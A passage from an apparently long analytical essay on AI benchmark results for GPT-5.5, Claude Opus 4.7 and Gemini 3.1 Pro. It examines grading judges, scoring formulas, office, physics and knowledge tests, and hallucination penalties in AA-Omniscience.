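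A judge can also be wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often their automatic grader agreed with human experts, giving full credit for the same verdict, half credit when only one of the two called a tie, and none for opposite verdicts. The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, close to the experts' 70.8% agreement with one another. Neither figure is very high, since two graders tossing coins would reach 50%. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's. It would probably be lower for two models as close as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A Gemini judge may also do better or worse than one based on GPT-5.

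Random errors of this sort make a lead look smaller. Suppose experts would prefer GPT-5.5's work 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them in 80% of cases, whichever model they prefer. GPT-5.5 would then win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%, of the comparisons. The greater danger is a consistent bias, such as one toward longer documents or tidier slides.

A judge much weaker than the models it grades may be more prone to such errors, because it can see the layout of a spreadsheet more easily than it can find a mistake in the formulas. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the judge here, would lose to GPT-5.5 in more than nine comparisons out of ten, based on its own verdicts or those of its predecessor. That doesn't disqualify it as a judge, since judging is easier than doing the work, but I would trust it more to separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini than from Opus 4.7.

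### OpenAI's tasks and OpenAI's own result

OpenAI wrote the assignments and has another 1,100 unreleased ones like them. It could train its models on these, though there is no evidence that it did so for GPT-5.5. The 220 public assignments are open to every developer, so Anthropic and Google could also benefit from training on them.

The assignments don't appear to favour OpenAI. In the original study, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude produced better-looking documents. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GDPval-AA, 17 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By 3 June, the newly released Claude Opus 4.8 had passed GPT-5.5 with a rating of 1890.

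OpenAI reports its own GDPval results as the share of assignments on which a model's work beats or equals a professional's. In its release post, OpenAI gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini rank in the same order on GDPval-AA, but the gaps between them differ. If each percentage were a plain win rate against the same human opponent, the Elo formula would put GPT-5.5 about 56 points above Opus 4.7 and 175 above Gemini, compared with 32 and 470 on GDPval-AA.

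This is probably partly because the model's work is being compared with different opponents. OpenAI's measure gives no credit for improving work beyond the professional's standard. In a direct comparison between two models, any further improvement can decide the result, so a Gemini document that would satisfy a client can lose to a GPT-5.5 document nearly every time.

OpenAI's 4.6-point lead over Opus 4.7 also calls for some caution. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions and more accurate work, scored 82.3% in the same table, 2.6 points below the standard GPT-5.5. Either the more expensive model is worse at office work, or differences of two or three points don't mean much on this test.

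The software around a model can make a bigger difference than any of these gaps. Artificial Analysis also ran the assignments through the developers' own chat products, and the June leaderboard lists both kinds of result.

| Model | In Stirrup | In the developer's chat product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 | 1319 | 133 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1227 | 1149 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1184 | 972 | 212 |

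The reasoning settings may not match exactly, but all three models scored lower in their own developers' products than in Stirrup, and the gaps were two to seven times GPT-5.5's April lead over Opus 4.7. The table also shows no sign that Stirrup disadvantages Google's models, since Gemini 3 Pro gained the most from it. A company's choice of software could easily reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on its office work.

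### A checklist instead of a comparison

APEX-Agents-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of a test from Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers. For the original test, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can solve only by searching those files, and estimated that a professional would need an average of 1.8 hours per task.

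One short example task is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the ticker KVUE, to two decimal places. The agent has to find the valuation model among the project files and take its implied share price. It then has to find the annual accounts with the right date and divide the price by the diluted earnings per share. An agent that uses the market price, or accounts from another year, will get a believable but wrong number.

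Artificial Analysis uses 452 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks. It leaves out two banking projects that depend on outside services, which leaves 132 tasks in banking, 160 in consulting and 160 in law. The agent runs in Stirrup for up to 200 turns. It starts with a few tools and has to look up and add any others it needs, such as those for mail or spreadsheets. Each model attempts every task three times, for a total of 1,356 attempts.

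Each task has one to ten requirements, four on average. Gemini 3 Flash, at low reasoning effort, checks the final answer and the changes to the files against each requirement. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them, so an agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of tasks with four requirements. In Mercor's own tests in January, the leading model met 39.5% of the requirements on an average task but passed only 24.0% of its attempts.

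Judging is much easier on APEX-Agents-AA than on GDPval-AA. Vidgen and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts on 747 requirements, and it made 11 mistakes, an accuracy of 98.5%. It wrongly failed 1.9% of the requirements that the work met and wrongly passed 1.3% of those it didn't. These mistakes add up over a task, so with four requirements the judge would wrongly fail about 7% of the attempts that deserved to pass. But this should affect all models about equally, so it should lower their scores more than it changes their ranking.

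Gemini 3 Flash was also the top-scoring model in Mercor's January ranking, one point ahead of GPT-5.2, so self-preference is again a possible concern. Vidgen and colleagues found one wrong pass among the 84 requirements they checked for Gemini 3 Flash's own work, a rate no higher than for other models. The sample is small, but a judge that only has to confirm a number or a clause has little room for favouritism. Style also matters less because 422 of the original 480 tasks require a written reply rather than a file.

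GPT-5.5 (xhigh) led APEX-Agents-AA in April, but Artificial Analysis announced the ranking without a score. Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.6 in third place out of 18 models with 33.04%, or 448 successful attempts, so GPT-5.5 must have passed about a third of its attempts or more. The size of its lead is unknown, and a small one would mean little, since Mercor's margin of error for the leading model was about three points either way even with eight attempts per task. Still, first place on a test graded by checklist makes it less likely that GPT-5.5's GDPval-AA rating comes mainly from attractive documents.

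## Science, coding, long-document and instruction tests answered without tools

In six more of the index tests, the model has to answer questions without searching the web, running code or correcting itself after seeing a result. These tests are CritPt (physics problems), AA-LCR (questions about long documents), Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond (expert questions), SciCode (scientific programming) and IFBench (exact instructions). Together they make up a little under half of the index. GPT-5.5 didn't come first on any of them, but it beat Claude Opus 4.7 on all six, by about one point on SciCode and up to 17 on IFBench.

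### Scores in April 2026

| Test | One question is worth | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 1.43 points | 27.1% | missing | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| AA-LCR | 1.00 | missing (73.3% at high) | missing | 70.3% | missing |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.05 | missing (43.0% at high) | missing | 39.6% | missing |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.51 | 93.5% | missing | 91.4% | missing |
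| SciCode | 0.35 | missing (55.9% at high) | missing | 54.5% | missing |
| IFBench | 0.34 | 75.9% | missing | 58.6% | missing |

The GPT-5.5 scores on CritPt, GPQA Diamond and IFBench come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5*, and the firm also lists Opus 4.7's scores on these tests. Both listings date from after April, but the firm's version history shows no change in how it grades these three tests. The firm did change how it grades the other three, so for those the table uses copies of its data from before the changes, in Design for Online's *Anthropic* for Opus 4.7 and *GPT-5.5 (high)* for GPT-5.5 at one setting below xhigh. Gemini's CritPt score comes from glia.ca.

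The companies' ranking on these tests is better documented than their scores. On 17 April, six days before GPT-5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google led on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, SciCode and IFBench, and OpenAI led on CritPt and AA-LCR.

### One physics problem from start to finish

More than 60 researchers at over 30 institutions wrote the 71 problems in CritPt, which cover 11 fields of physics. One problem is an example and the other 70 are scored. They are research-level and unpublished, so a model can't have memorised a solution.

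A much simpler, invented problem shows how an item works. Four quantum bits store a message in a code. Noise flips each bit independently with probability p. A check reveals whether the number of flips was odd, but not which bits flipped, and the experimenters discard the runs in which it was odd. Two flips damage the message, but flipping all four bits leaves it intact. What is the probability that the message is intact in a run they keep?

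The kept runs have zero, two or four flips. No flips happen with probability (1 − p)⁴ and four flips with probability p⁴. There are six ways to choose two bits out of four, so two flips happen with probability 6p²(1 − p)². The message survives in the first and last cases, which gives

P(intact) = [(1 − p)⁴ + p⁴] / [(1 − p)⁴ + 6p²(1 − p)² + p⁴]

A model that overlooks the harmless case of four flips will leave p⁴ out of the numerator. The formula will then be wrong, although for p = 0.1 the result only changes from 0.9310 to 0.9309. A real CritPt problem would probably also require the model to work out for itself which flips are harmless.

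Artificial Analysis runs each problem in two steps. The model first solves it, reasoning at any length, and then rewrites its result in a fixed code format, which here would be a formula in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. CritPt's own server compares the result with the correct answer and gives no credit for a sound derivation with a slip in the last line. Other problems ask for a number or for a Python function, which the server runs on test cases.

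Each model attempted each of the 70 problems five times, for 350 attempts in all. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 95 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 62 and Opus 4.7 in 42.

When CritPt joined the index in January 2026, the best score was 11.6%, or about 41 successful attempts. Less than four months later, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice that. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 12.0%, which would have narrowly led in January but is below the 12.6% scored by the older Claude Opus 4.6.

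Progress was slower after April. By late November, the best result in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* was 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2. However, the low scores may have been partly due to the test itself. A second version of CritPt has since corrected errors, typos and underspecified questions, and Artificial Analysis lets models execute Python code over as many as 50 turns when it runs this version. At its launch, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%. Nobody has separated the effect of the corrections from that of the tools, but GPT-5.5's 27.1% probably understates what it could do with the software a physicist normally uses.

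### Reading 100,000 tokens of documents

AA-LCR has 100 questions, each about a set of documents totaling about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The documents include company reports, government consultations, legal texts, academic papers and survey results. The model receives the whole set with the question and has to reason across several documents to find the answer. The test has about 230 documents totaling 3 million tokens, but the sets for all 100 questions add up to about 10 million, so a typical document must be used in about three questions.

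A judge model then grades the answer as right or wrong. It receives the question, the official answer and the tested model's answer, but not the documents. In April the judge was Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched off, the same model that simulated the customer in τ²-Bench Telecom. The published scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that the firm ran each question three times.

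The judge grades responses only against the official answer, so a mistake in that answer can make the score wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which corrected 16 of the 100 official answers, clarified the instructions and used a newer judge. Opus 4.7 rose from 70.3% to 78.7%, and GPT-5.5 at xhigh scores 84.3% on the new version. If correct responses to all 16 of those questions would have been marked wrong in April, a perfect model would have scored only 84%. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so the true ceiling was probably somewhat higher.

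### Why another OpenAI model could do better

Artificial Analysis didn't name the OpenAI models that beat GPT-5.5 on CritPt and AA-LCR. The one on CritPt was most likely GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI charges six times as much per token for GPT-5.5 Pro as for GPT-5.5, presumably because the Pro version does more computation for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro is less likely because developers couldn't use it until the day after the announcement, and Artificial Analysis's early access was to the five settings of the standard model. The standard GPT-5.4 is also unlikely, because GPT-5.5 beat it on every science and mathematics test in OpenAI's launch table.

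The results in the same OpenAI table suggest where extra computation helps. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, while GPT-5.5 scored 35.4%. GPT-5.4 Pro was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but it trailed on the office assignments of GDPval, with 82.0% against 84.9%. A physics problem has one right answer, and a model with extra computation can derive it a second way or check that the formula behaves sensibly when p is zero. There is no comparable check for a slide deck. An older Pro model could therefore beat a newer standard one on CritPt and still be weaker for most work.

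This explanation fits AA-LCR less well, because the hard part of that test is keeping track of a long text. GPT-5.5 improved at that, but mostly with texts much longer than AA-LCR's. OpenAI's launch table includes MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation.

| Length of text in tokens | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 90.0% | 90.5% |
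| 64,000 to 128,000 | 83.1% | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 87.5% | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 81.5% | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | 36.6% |

AA-LCR falls in the second row, where the older model was ahead. So GPT-5.4 or one of its predecessors could easily have led AA-LCR by a few questions, even though GPT-5.5 is far better with a text of half a million tokens. GPT-5.5 also writes less than GPT-5.4, which might mean it rereads and double-checks less. With only 100 questions and up to 16 faulty official answers, a lead of a point or two on this test isn't worth much explanation.

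### Second place behind Gemini

GPT-5.5's three second-place results were probably on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and SciCode. IFBench is unlikely to be one of them, because Doroshenko reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 81.2% on it, well above GPT-5.5's score.

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 2,500 questions from mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Its creators tested candidate questions on six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and favored those the models could not answer. This selection lowered the models' initial scores, and Artificial Analysis advises against comparing those six with later models. The firm uses only the 2,158 questions without images. Each model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence percentage, but only the answer counts toward the score. Some questions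 are multiple choice, but guessing helps much less on those that require a name or a number.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions chosen from a set of 448 in biology, physics and chemistry because two experts in the field both answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong. Each question is multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. A short program finds the letter that the model chose, so scoring doesn't involve a judge model.

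SciCode takes 80 problems from scientific laboratories in 16 disciplines and breaks them into steps. For each step, the model reads background information written by scientists, the code for the earlier steps and the first line of the function it has to write. It can't run its code before submitting it. A program then tests the function. Each step is scored separately, so scores are higher than they would be if a model had to finish whole problems. At about four steps per problem, a model that gets each step right 56% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 10% of the problems (0.56⁴). The full collection has 338 steps, but Artificial Analysis counts 288 in the test set, and the table of scores uses 288 to calculate the value of one step.

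In April, Artificial Analysis also stopped any SciCode program that ran longer than 60 seconds, so correct code could fail for being slow. In September it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the old answers. GPT-5.5 scores 55.8% at xhigh effort under the new limit, close to its 55.9% at high effort under the old one, so the old limit probably didn't lower its score much.

Gemini's exact April scores are missing for all three tests, but OpenAI's launch table gives some idea of the gaps. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini scored 94.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, a difference of between one and two questions. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini scored 44.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, a difference of about 65 of the 2,158 text questions. The gap may have been smaller in Artificial Analysis's own runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 43.0% even at high effort. For SciCode, we know only that Gemini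 scored more than about 56%, because it was ahead of GPT-5.5.

### Instructions that a program can check

IFBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 294 prompts that combine an ordinary request with requirements on the form of the reply. The 58 kinds of requirement involve things like counting, formatting and rearranging sentences. A prompt might ask for a short biography in which a particular word appears exactly three times. A program checks the reply, and the model gets credit for a prompt only if it meets every requirement. The program also checks the reply without its first or last line and without asterisks, so an opening line such as "Here is your biography" doesn't cause a failure.

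Each model answers every prompt five times, for a total of 1,470 replies. GPT-5.5 passed on 1,116 of them and Opus 4.7 on about 861. This 17-point difference, or 51 prompts per run, is the largest between the two models on any of these six tests.

The program doesn't grade the content, so an excellent biography fails if it includes the word four times instead of three. Opus 4.7's low score means that it often misses exact requirements like this, which is a problem if other software has to process its replies, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstands what people want. Grok 4.20's rankings are evidence that the skill is narrow. It was second out of 390 models on IFBench but only 45th in Doroshenko's combined rating, where Opus 4.7 was 13th. Developers can also train models on such requirements easily, because a program can score millions of replies automatically. The 58 kinds of requirement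 in IFBench are meant to differ from those that models usually train on, but some developers have probably put more effort into this type of exercise than others.

### Which tests still separated the leaders

GPQA Diamond was saturated by April. GPT-5.5 got about 13 of the 198 questions wrong and Opus 4.7 about 17. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini are within one and a half questions of one another. With gaps this small, a few questions with debatable answers could decide the order.

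GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were only four steps apart out of 288 on SciCode. One would expect a larger gap, since the best models failed more than 40% of the steps. Perhaps many of the remaining steps are hard for every model, for example because the specification is vague or the model can't run its code. The two models were also close on AA-LCR, where they were three questions apart and the ceiling may have been as low as 84%.

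A gap of about the same size means more on Humanity's Last Exam because the test has many more questions. GPT-5.5's 3.4-point lead there, calculated with the score at high effort in place of xhigh, amounts to 73 questions. The best models also still scored below 50%. It is unclear how much higher they could have scored, because researchers later produced a cleaned-up version with only 1,000 questions, which suggests that some of the original ones were faulty.

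CritPt separated the leaders best. It has only 70 problems, but GPT-5.5 had more than twice as many successful attempts as Opus 4.7 and 50% more than Gemini. The gap in points between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 was even larger on IFBench, but instruction following is a weaker indicator of a model's general ability.

### Why OpenAI's table puts Claude ahead

OpenAI reported that Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.7 trailed GPT-5.5. On both this test and GPQA Diamond, the two testers' scores are close for GPT-5.5 but differ for Opus 4.7.

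| Model | GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's table | GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's table | Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 41.4% | 43.0% (at high) |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | missing | 39.8% | missing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 91.4% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | missing | 44.4% | missing |

OpenAI ran the GPT models at xhigh. It doesn't say where the other companies' scores come from, but those companies probably published them.

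The choice of questions could explain the difference in GPT-5.5's scores, but not in Opus 4.7's. OpenAI's table may cover all 2,500 questions, including 342 with images that Artificial Analysis leaves out. If so, GPT-5.5's 41.4% is about 1,035 correct answers. It got about 928 text questions right at high effort, so it would have needed 107 of the image questions, or 31%. A lower success rate on images than on text is believable. Opus 4.7's 46.9% is about 1,173 correct answers. It got about 855 text questions right, so it would have needed 318 of the image questions, or 93%, even though it failed most of the text questions.

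The model used to judge answers accounts for a little more of the difference. In April, Artificial Analysis used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to decide whether an answer matched the official one. When the firm moved to a newer judge in August 2026, Opus 4.7's score rose to 42.3%, so the old judge had apparently rejected some correct answers. GPT-5.5's score also rose, to 45.8% at xhigh. Even with the newer judge, Opus 4.7 would need to answer about three quarters of the image questions correctly to reach 46.9% overall.

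Most of the disagreement about Opus 4.7 therefore probably comes from how the testers ran the model. GPQA Diamond supports this. It has no judge model, and both testers presumably used the same 198 questions, yet Opus 4.7 scored 2.8 points lower in Artificial Analysis's test, a difference of five or six questions. The prompt wording or the limit on answer length could have contributed. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 with what Anthropic calls adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides how long to think about each question, and it may have thought less under Artificial Analysis's prompts than under Anthropic's. Refusals are another possible cause, since some questions touch on dangerous biology or chemistry, but Artificial Analysis says blocked questions have no material effect on its scores.

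The simplest explanation, as with OpenAI's high scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, is that each developer knows how to get the best results from its own model and publishes them. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, so its scores are the better basis for comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, though Anthropic's customers may well get more correct answers from Opus 4.7 than Artificial Analysis did. If the index had used 46.9% for Opus 4.7 instead of 39.6%, the model's total would have been almost a point higher.

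## Factual knowledge and wrong guesses: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience takes away a point for each wrong answer, while most question-and-answer tests score a wrong answer the same as a blank one. A model that doesn't know a fact therefore scores better on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer. GPT-5.5 gave more right answers than any earlier model, but it hardly ever declined, and its net score was lower than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

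### How the questions are written and graded

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. All four authors work at Artificial Analysis, and two founded it. The firm published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

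The model being tested has no search engine or documents. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to say when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then compares the reply with the official answer and gives one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly right, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as declining.

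Google models graded the answers throughout version 4.0. Artificial Analysis started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did, and switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview when Google deprecated the first one. As with the checklist on APEX-Agents-AA, favouritism is a small risk, though one grader can be stricter than another about near misses.

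### Three scores from four grades

Let c be the number of right answers, p partly right, i wrong, and a declined. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the firm called the Omniscience Index in April, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. The other two figures are enough to calculate it:

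net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy), with all figures in percent

Artificial Analysis reported 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. The model therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, the net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page the day after the release. GPT-5.5 got about 3,420 questions right and 2,220 wrong. On the remaining 360 or so, it gave a partly right answer or said it did not know.

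The announcement gives a hallucination rate of 36% for Opus 4.7, and Doroshenko lists an unrounded net score of 26.17. Solving the equation for accuracy gives (26.17 + 36) / 1.36, or 45.7%. The same calculation gives about 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 33.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
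|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 45.7 | 19.5 | 34.8 | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |

These gaps in net score are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each model answers each question only once. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on several models, the standard deviation was below 0.005. If they used a scale from −1 to 1, 0.005 equals half a point here.

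GPT-5.5's record for accuracy is less secure, because Google's older Gemini 3 Pro Preview was only one point behind at 56%. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family, and even a small bias of that kind could account for the one-point lead.

### What the 86% means

GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that the model makes up, which is impossible because 57% of its replies were correct. Some news coverage has made the same mistake by defining the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers.

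A user would probably care more about the share of a model's attempted answers that are wrong. If partly right replies count as declined, GPT-5.5 answered 94 of every 100 questions and got 37 of those 94 wrong, or 39%. The share was 30% for Opus 4.7 and 29% for Gemini. These rates are high because the questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and the models can't look anything up. They are a poor guide to how often GPT-5.5 is wrong on everyday questions.

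The rate can also be misleading when one model answers far more questions correctly than another. In January, VentureBeat reported a 51% hallucination rate for OpenAI's older GPT-5.1. That model's net score at the test's launch was between 0 and 4.8, so it must have answered 34% to 37% of the questions correctly and about a third incorrectly. GPT-5.5's rate is 35 points higher, but it gave only about four more wrong answers per 100 questions, and at least 20 more right ones.

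The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) called the model more of a step backward in declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. That is fair compared with GPT-5.1, but Artificial Analysis found a modest improvement over GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor.

Another benchmark, BullshitBench, provides some evidence of the same habit. It consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 challenged the premise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5.4, while Claude models did best. GPT-5.5 Pro did so only about 35% of the time, so extra computation didn't help. Spotting a nonsensical question is a different skill from recognising a gap in one's knowledge, but both tests measure whether a model answers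 when it shouldn't.

### Where the 14-point gain came from

GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis attributed the gain mainly to knowledge. Accuracy rose by only about half as much. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one changes the score on that question from −1 to +1, so one extra right answer can add two points.

GPT-5.4's net score must have been about 6. Artificial Analysis didn't publish its accuracy or hallucination rate in the announcement, but they can't have been far from GPT-5.5's. If GPT-5.4's hallucination rate was 90%, its accuracy was (6 + 90) / 1.90, or 50.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved on that by 6.5 points. With the hallucination rate unchanged at 90%, that accuracy gain would have raised the net score by 12.3 points, and the drop to 86% would have added the other 1.7. Any hallucination rate between 86% and 100% for GPT-5.4 implies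 an accuracy gain of 4 to 7.5 points.

A later training cutoff can't explain much of this, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025. GPT-5.5 must have retained more of what was already available to its predecessors.

Google improved in the opposite way, by having its newer model decline more of the questions that the older one would have got wrong. In January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy, an 88% hallucination rate and a net score of 13, so it got about 40 of every 100 questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy but got 22.5 of every 100 wrong, which accounts for nearly all of its 20-point gain.

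This comparison also helps show whether lucky guesses raised GPT-5.5's accuracy. Opus 4.7 declined, or answered only partly, about 35 questions in every 100. If it had guessed on all of them and got a third right, it would have matched GPT-5.5's 57%. But Google's newer Gemini gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions without losing accuracy, so such guesses seem to succeed far less than a third of the time. The newer Gemini may have learned enough new facts to hide a small loss. Still, most of GPT-5.5's 11-point accuracy lead over Opus 4.7 probably reflects knowledge, while its two-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could easily come from guessing.

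### How the test entered the index

If VentureBeat is right that version 4.0 of the index gives accuracy and hallucination rate separate, equal weights, the net score isn't part of the index. A lower hallucination rate has to raise the index, so the hallucination component must be 100% minus the rate. Artificial Analysis uses this figure in later versions and calls it the "non-hallucination rate". GPT-5.5's non-hallucination rate was 14%.

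GPT-5.5's published index score of 60 supports equal weighting of accuracy and non-hallucination, which gave the earlier estimate of 60.1. Using the net score of 20 directly would give 58.2, rescaling it to run from 0 to 100 would give 63.2, and giving accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination would give 61.0. Equal weighting fits best, but this isn't proof because some of the other weights are estimates.

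The choice hurt GPT-5.5, whose scores on the two parts average 35.5, against 54.9 for Opus 4.7 and 52.5 for Gemini. GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7 by six points on net score but by 19 in the index calculation. The guessing half alone lowered its index score by about three points relative to Opus 4.7. Gemini had a better net score than Opus 4.7 but a lower average on the two parts.

Counting the two parts equally can reward a model too much for declining to answer. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have 0% accuracy and 100% non-hallucination, for an average of 50, well above GPT-5.5. No leading model does this, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, comes close enough to illustrate the problem. It got only 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so its average is 45. It would have earned more index points from this test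 than GPT-5.5, even though its net score was about −6.

Weighting accuracy and non-hallucination equally also creates an odd incentive. If GPT-5.5 declined one question it had got wrong, its non-hallucination rate would rise by 1/2,580, because 2,580 questions are in the denominator. If it answered that question correctly instead, its accuracy would rise by only 1/6,000, and its non-hallucination rate would rise slightly. Declining would therefore be worth about 1.75 times as much as answering correctly, whereas under the net score a correct answer is worth twice as much as declining. In June, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of accuracy relative to non-hallucination, which makes the two changes worth almost exactly the same for a model like GPT-5.5.

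### Whether guessing should cost points

Wrong answers should be penalized because scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing. A guess is more likely to score than a blank, so a developer who trains a model to do well on ordinary tests will end up with one that always answers. In its launch post for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up factual information, but accepts that failed attempts can be useful in other tasks, such as writing a new feature for a program. Running the code will usually expose a bad attempt, but a reader can't tell that a date is false just by looking at it.

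How large the penalty should be is harder to settle. If a model has a probability q of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points, then answering is worth

q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 33%. No single value of k suits every user, because a doctor looking up a dose would want a much higher threshold than someone looking for a lead to check.

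Jackson and colleagues have doubts about their choice of k = 1. At launch, a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36, because all but three models had negative scores. They suggest that a future version could use a half-point penalty. The table shows the April results under different penalties.

| Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
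|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 45.7 | 55 |
| 0.5 points | 38.5 | 35.9 | 43.8 |
| 1 point | 20 | 26.2 | 32.5 |
| 2 points | −17 | 6.6 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.65 points, so which of the two is better depends on the user. It beats Gemini only if the penalty is below roughly 0.14 points, and few people who rely on an answer would consider a mistake that minor.

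One objection to penalizing wrong guesses is that an uncertain guess can still be useful. The grading instructions partly allow for this. In one of their examples, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as declining to answer, which carries no penalty. A model can therefore offer its best guess without risk if it says it is unsure. However, it gets no credit for including the right name, and the instruction to reply with just the answer discourages such replies.

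The instructions also don't tell the model how many points it loses for a wrong answer. Two models with the same knowledge, equally good at judging how likely they are to be right, could have very different hallucination rates if one answers at 30% confidence and the other only at 70%. The published results don't show whether GPT-5.5's 86% rate comes from misjudging how likely it is to be right or from answering despite low confidence. A stricter prompt could help in the second case.

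Testing memory matters less when a model can look facts up, but the model still has to recognise when it should. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that misjudges its own knowledge will run unnecessary searches and skip necessary ones. A model that answers 94% of hard questions from memory, even when told to admit ignorance, may also search too rarely.

### Newer models and a revised question set

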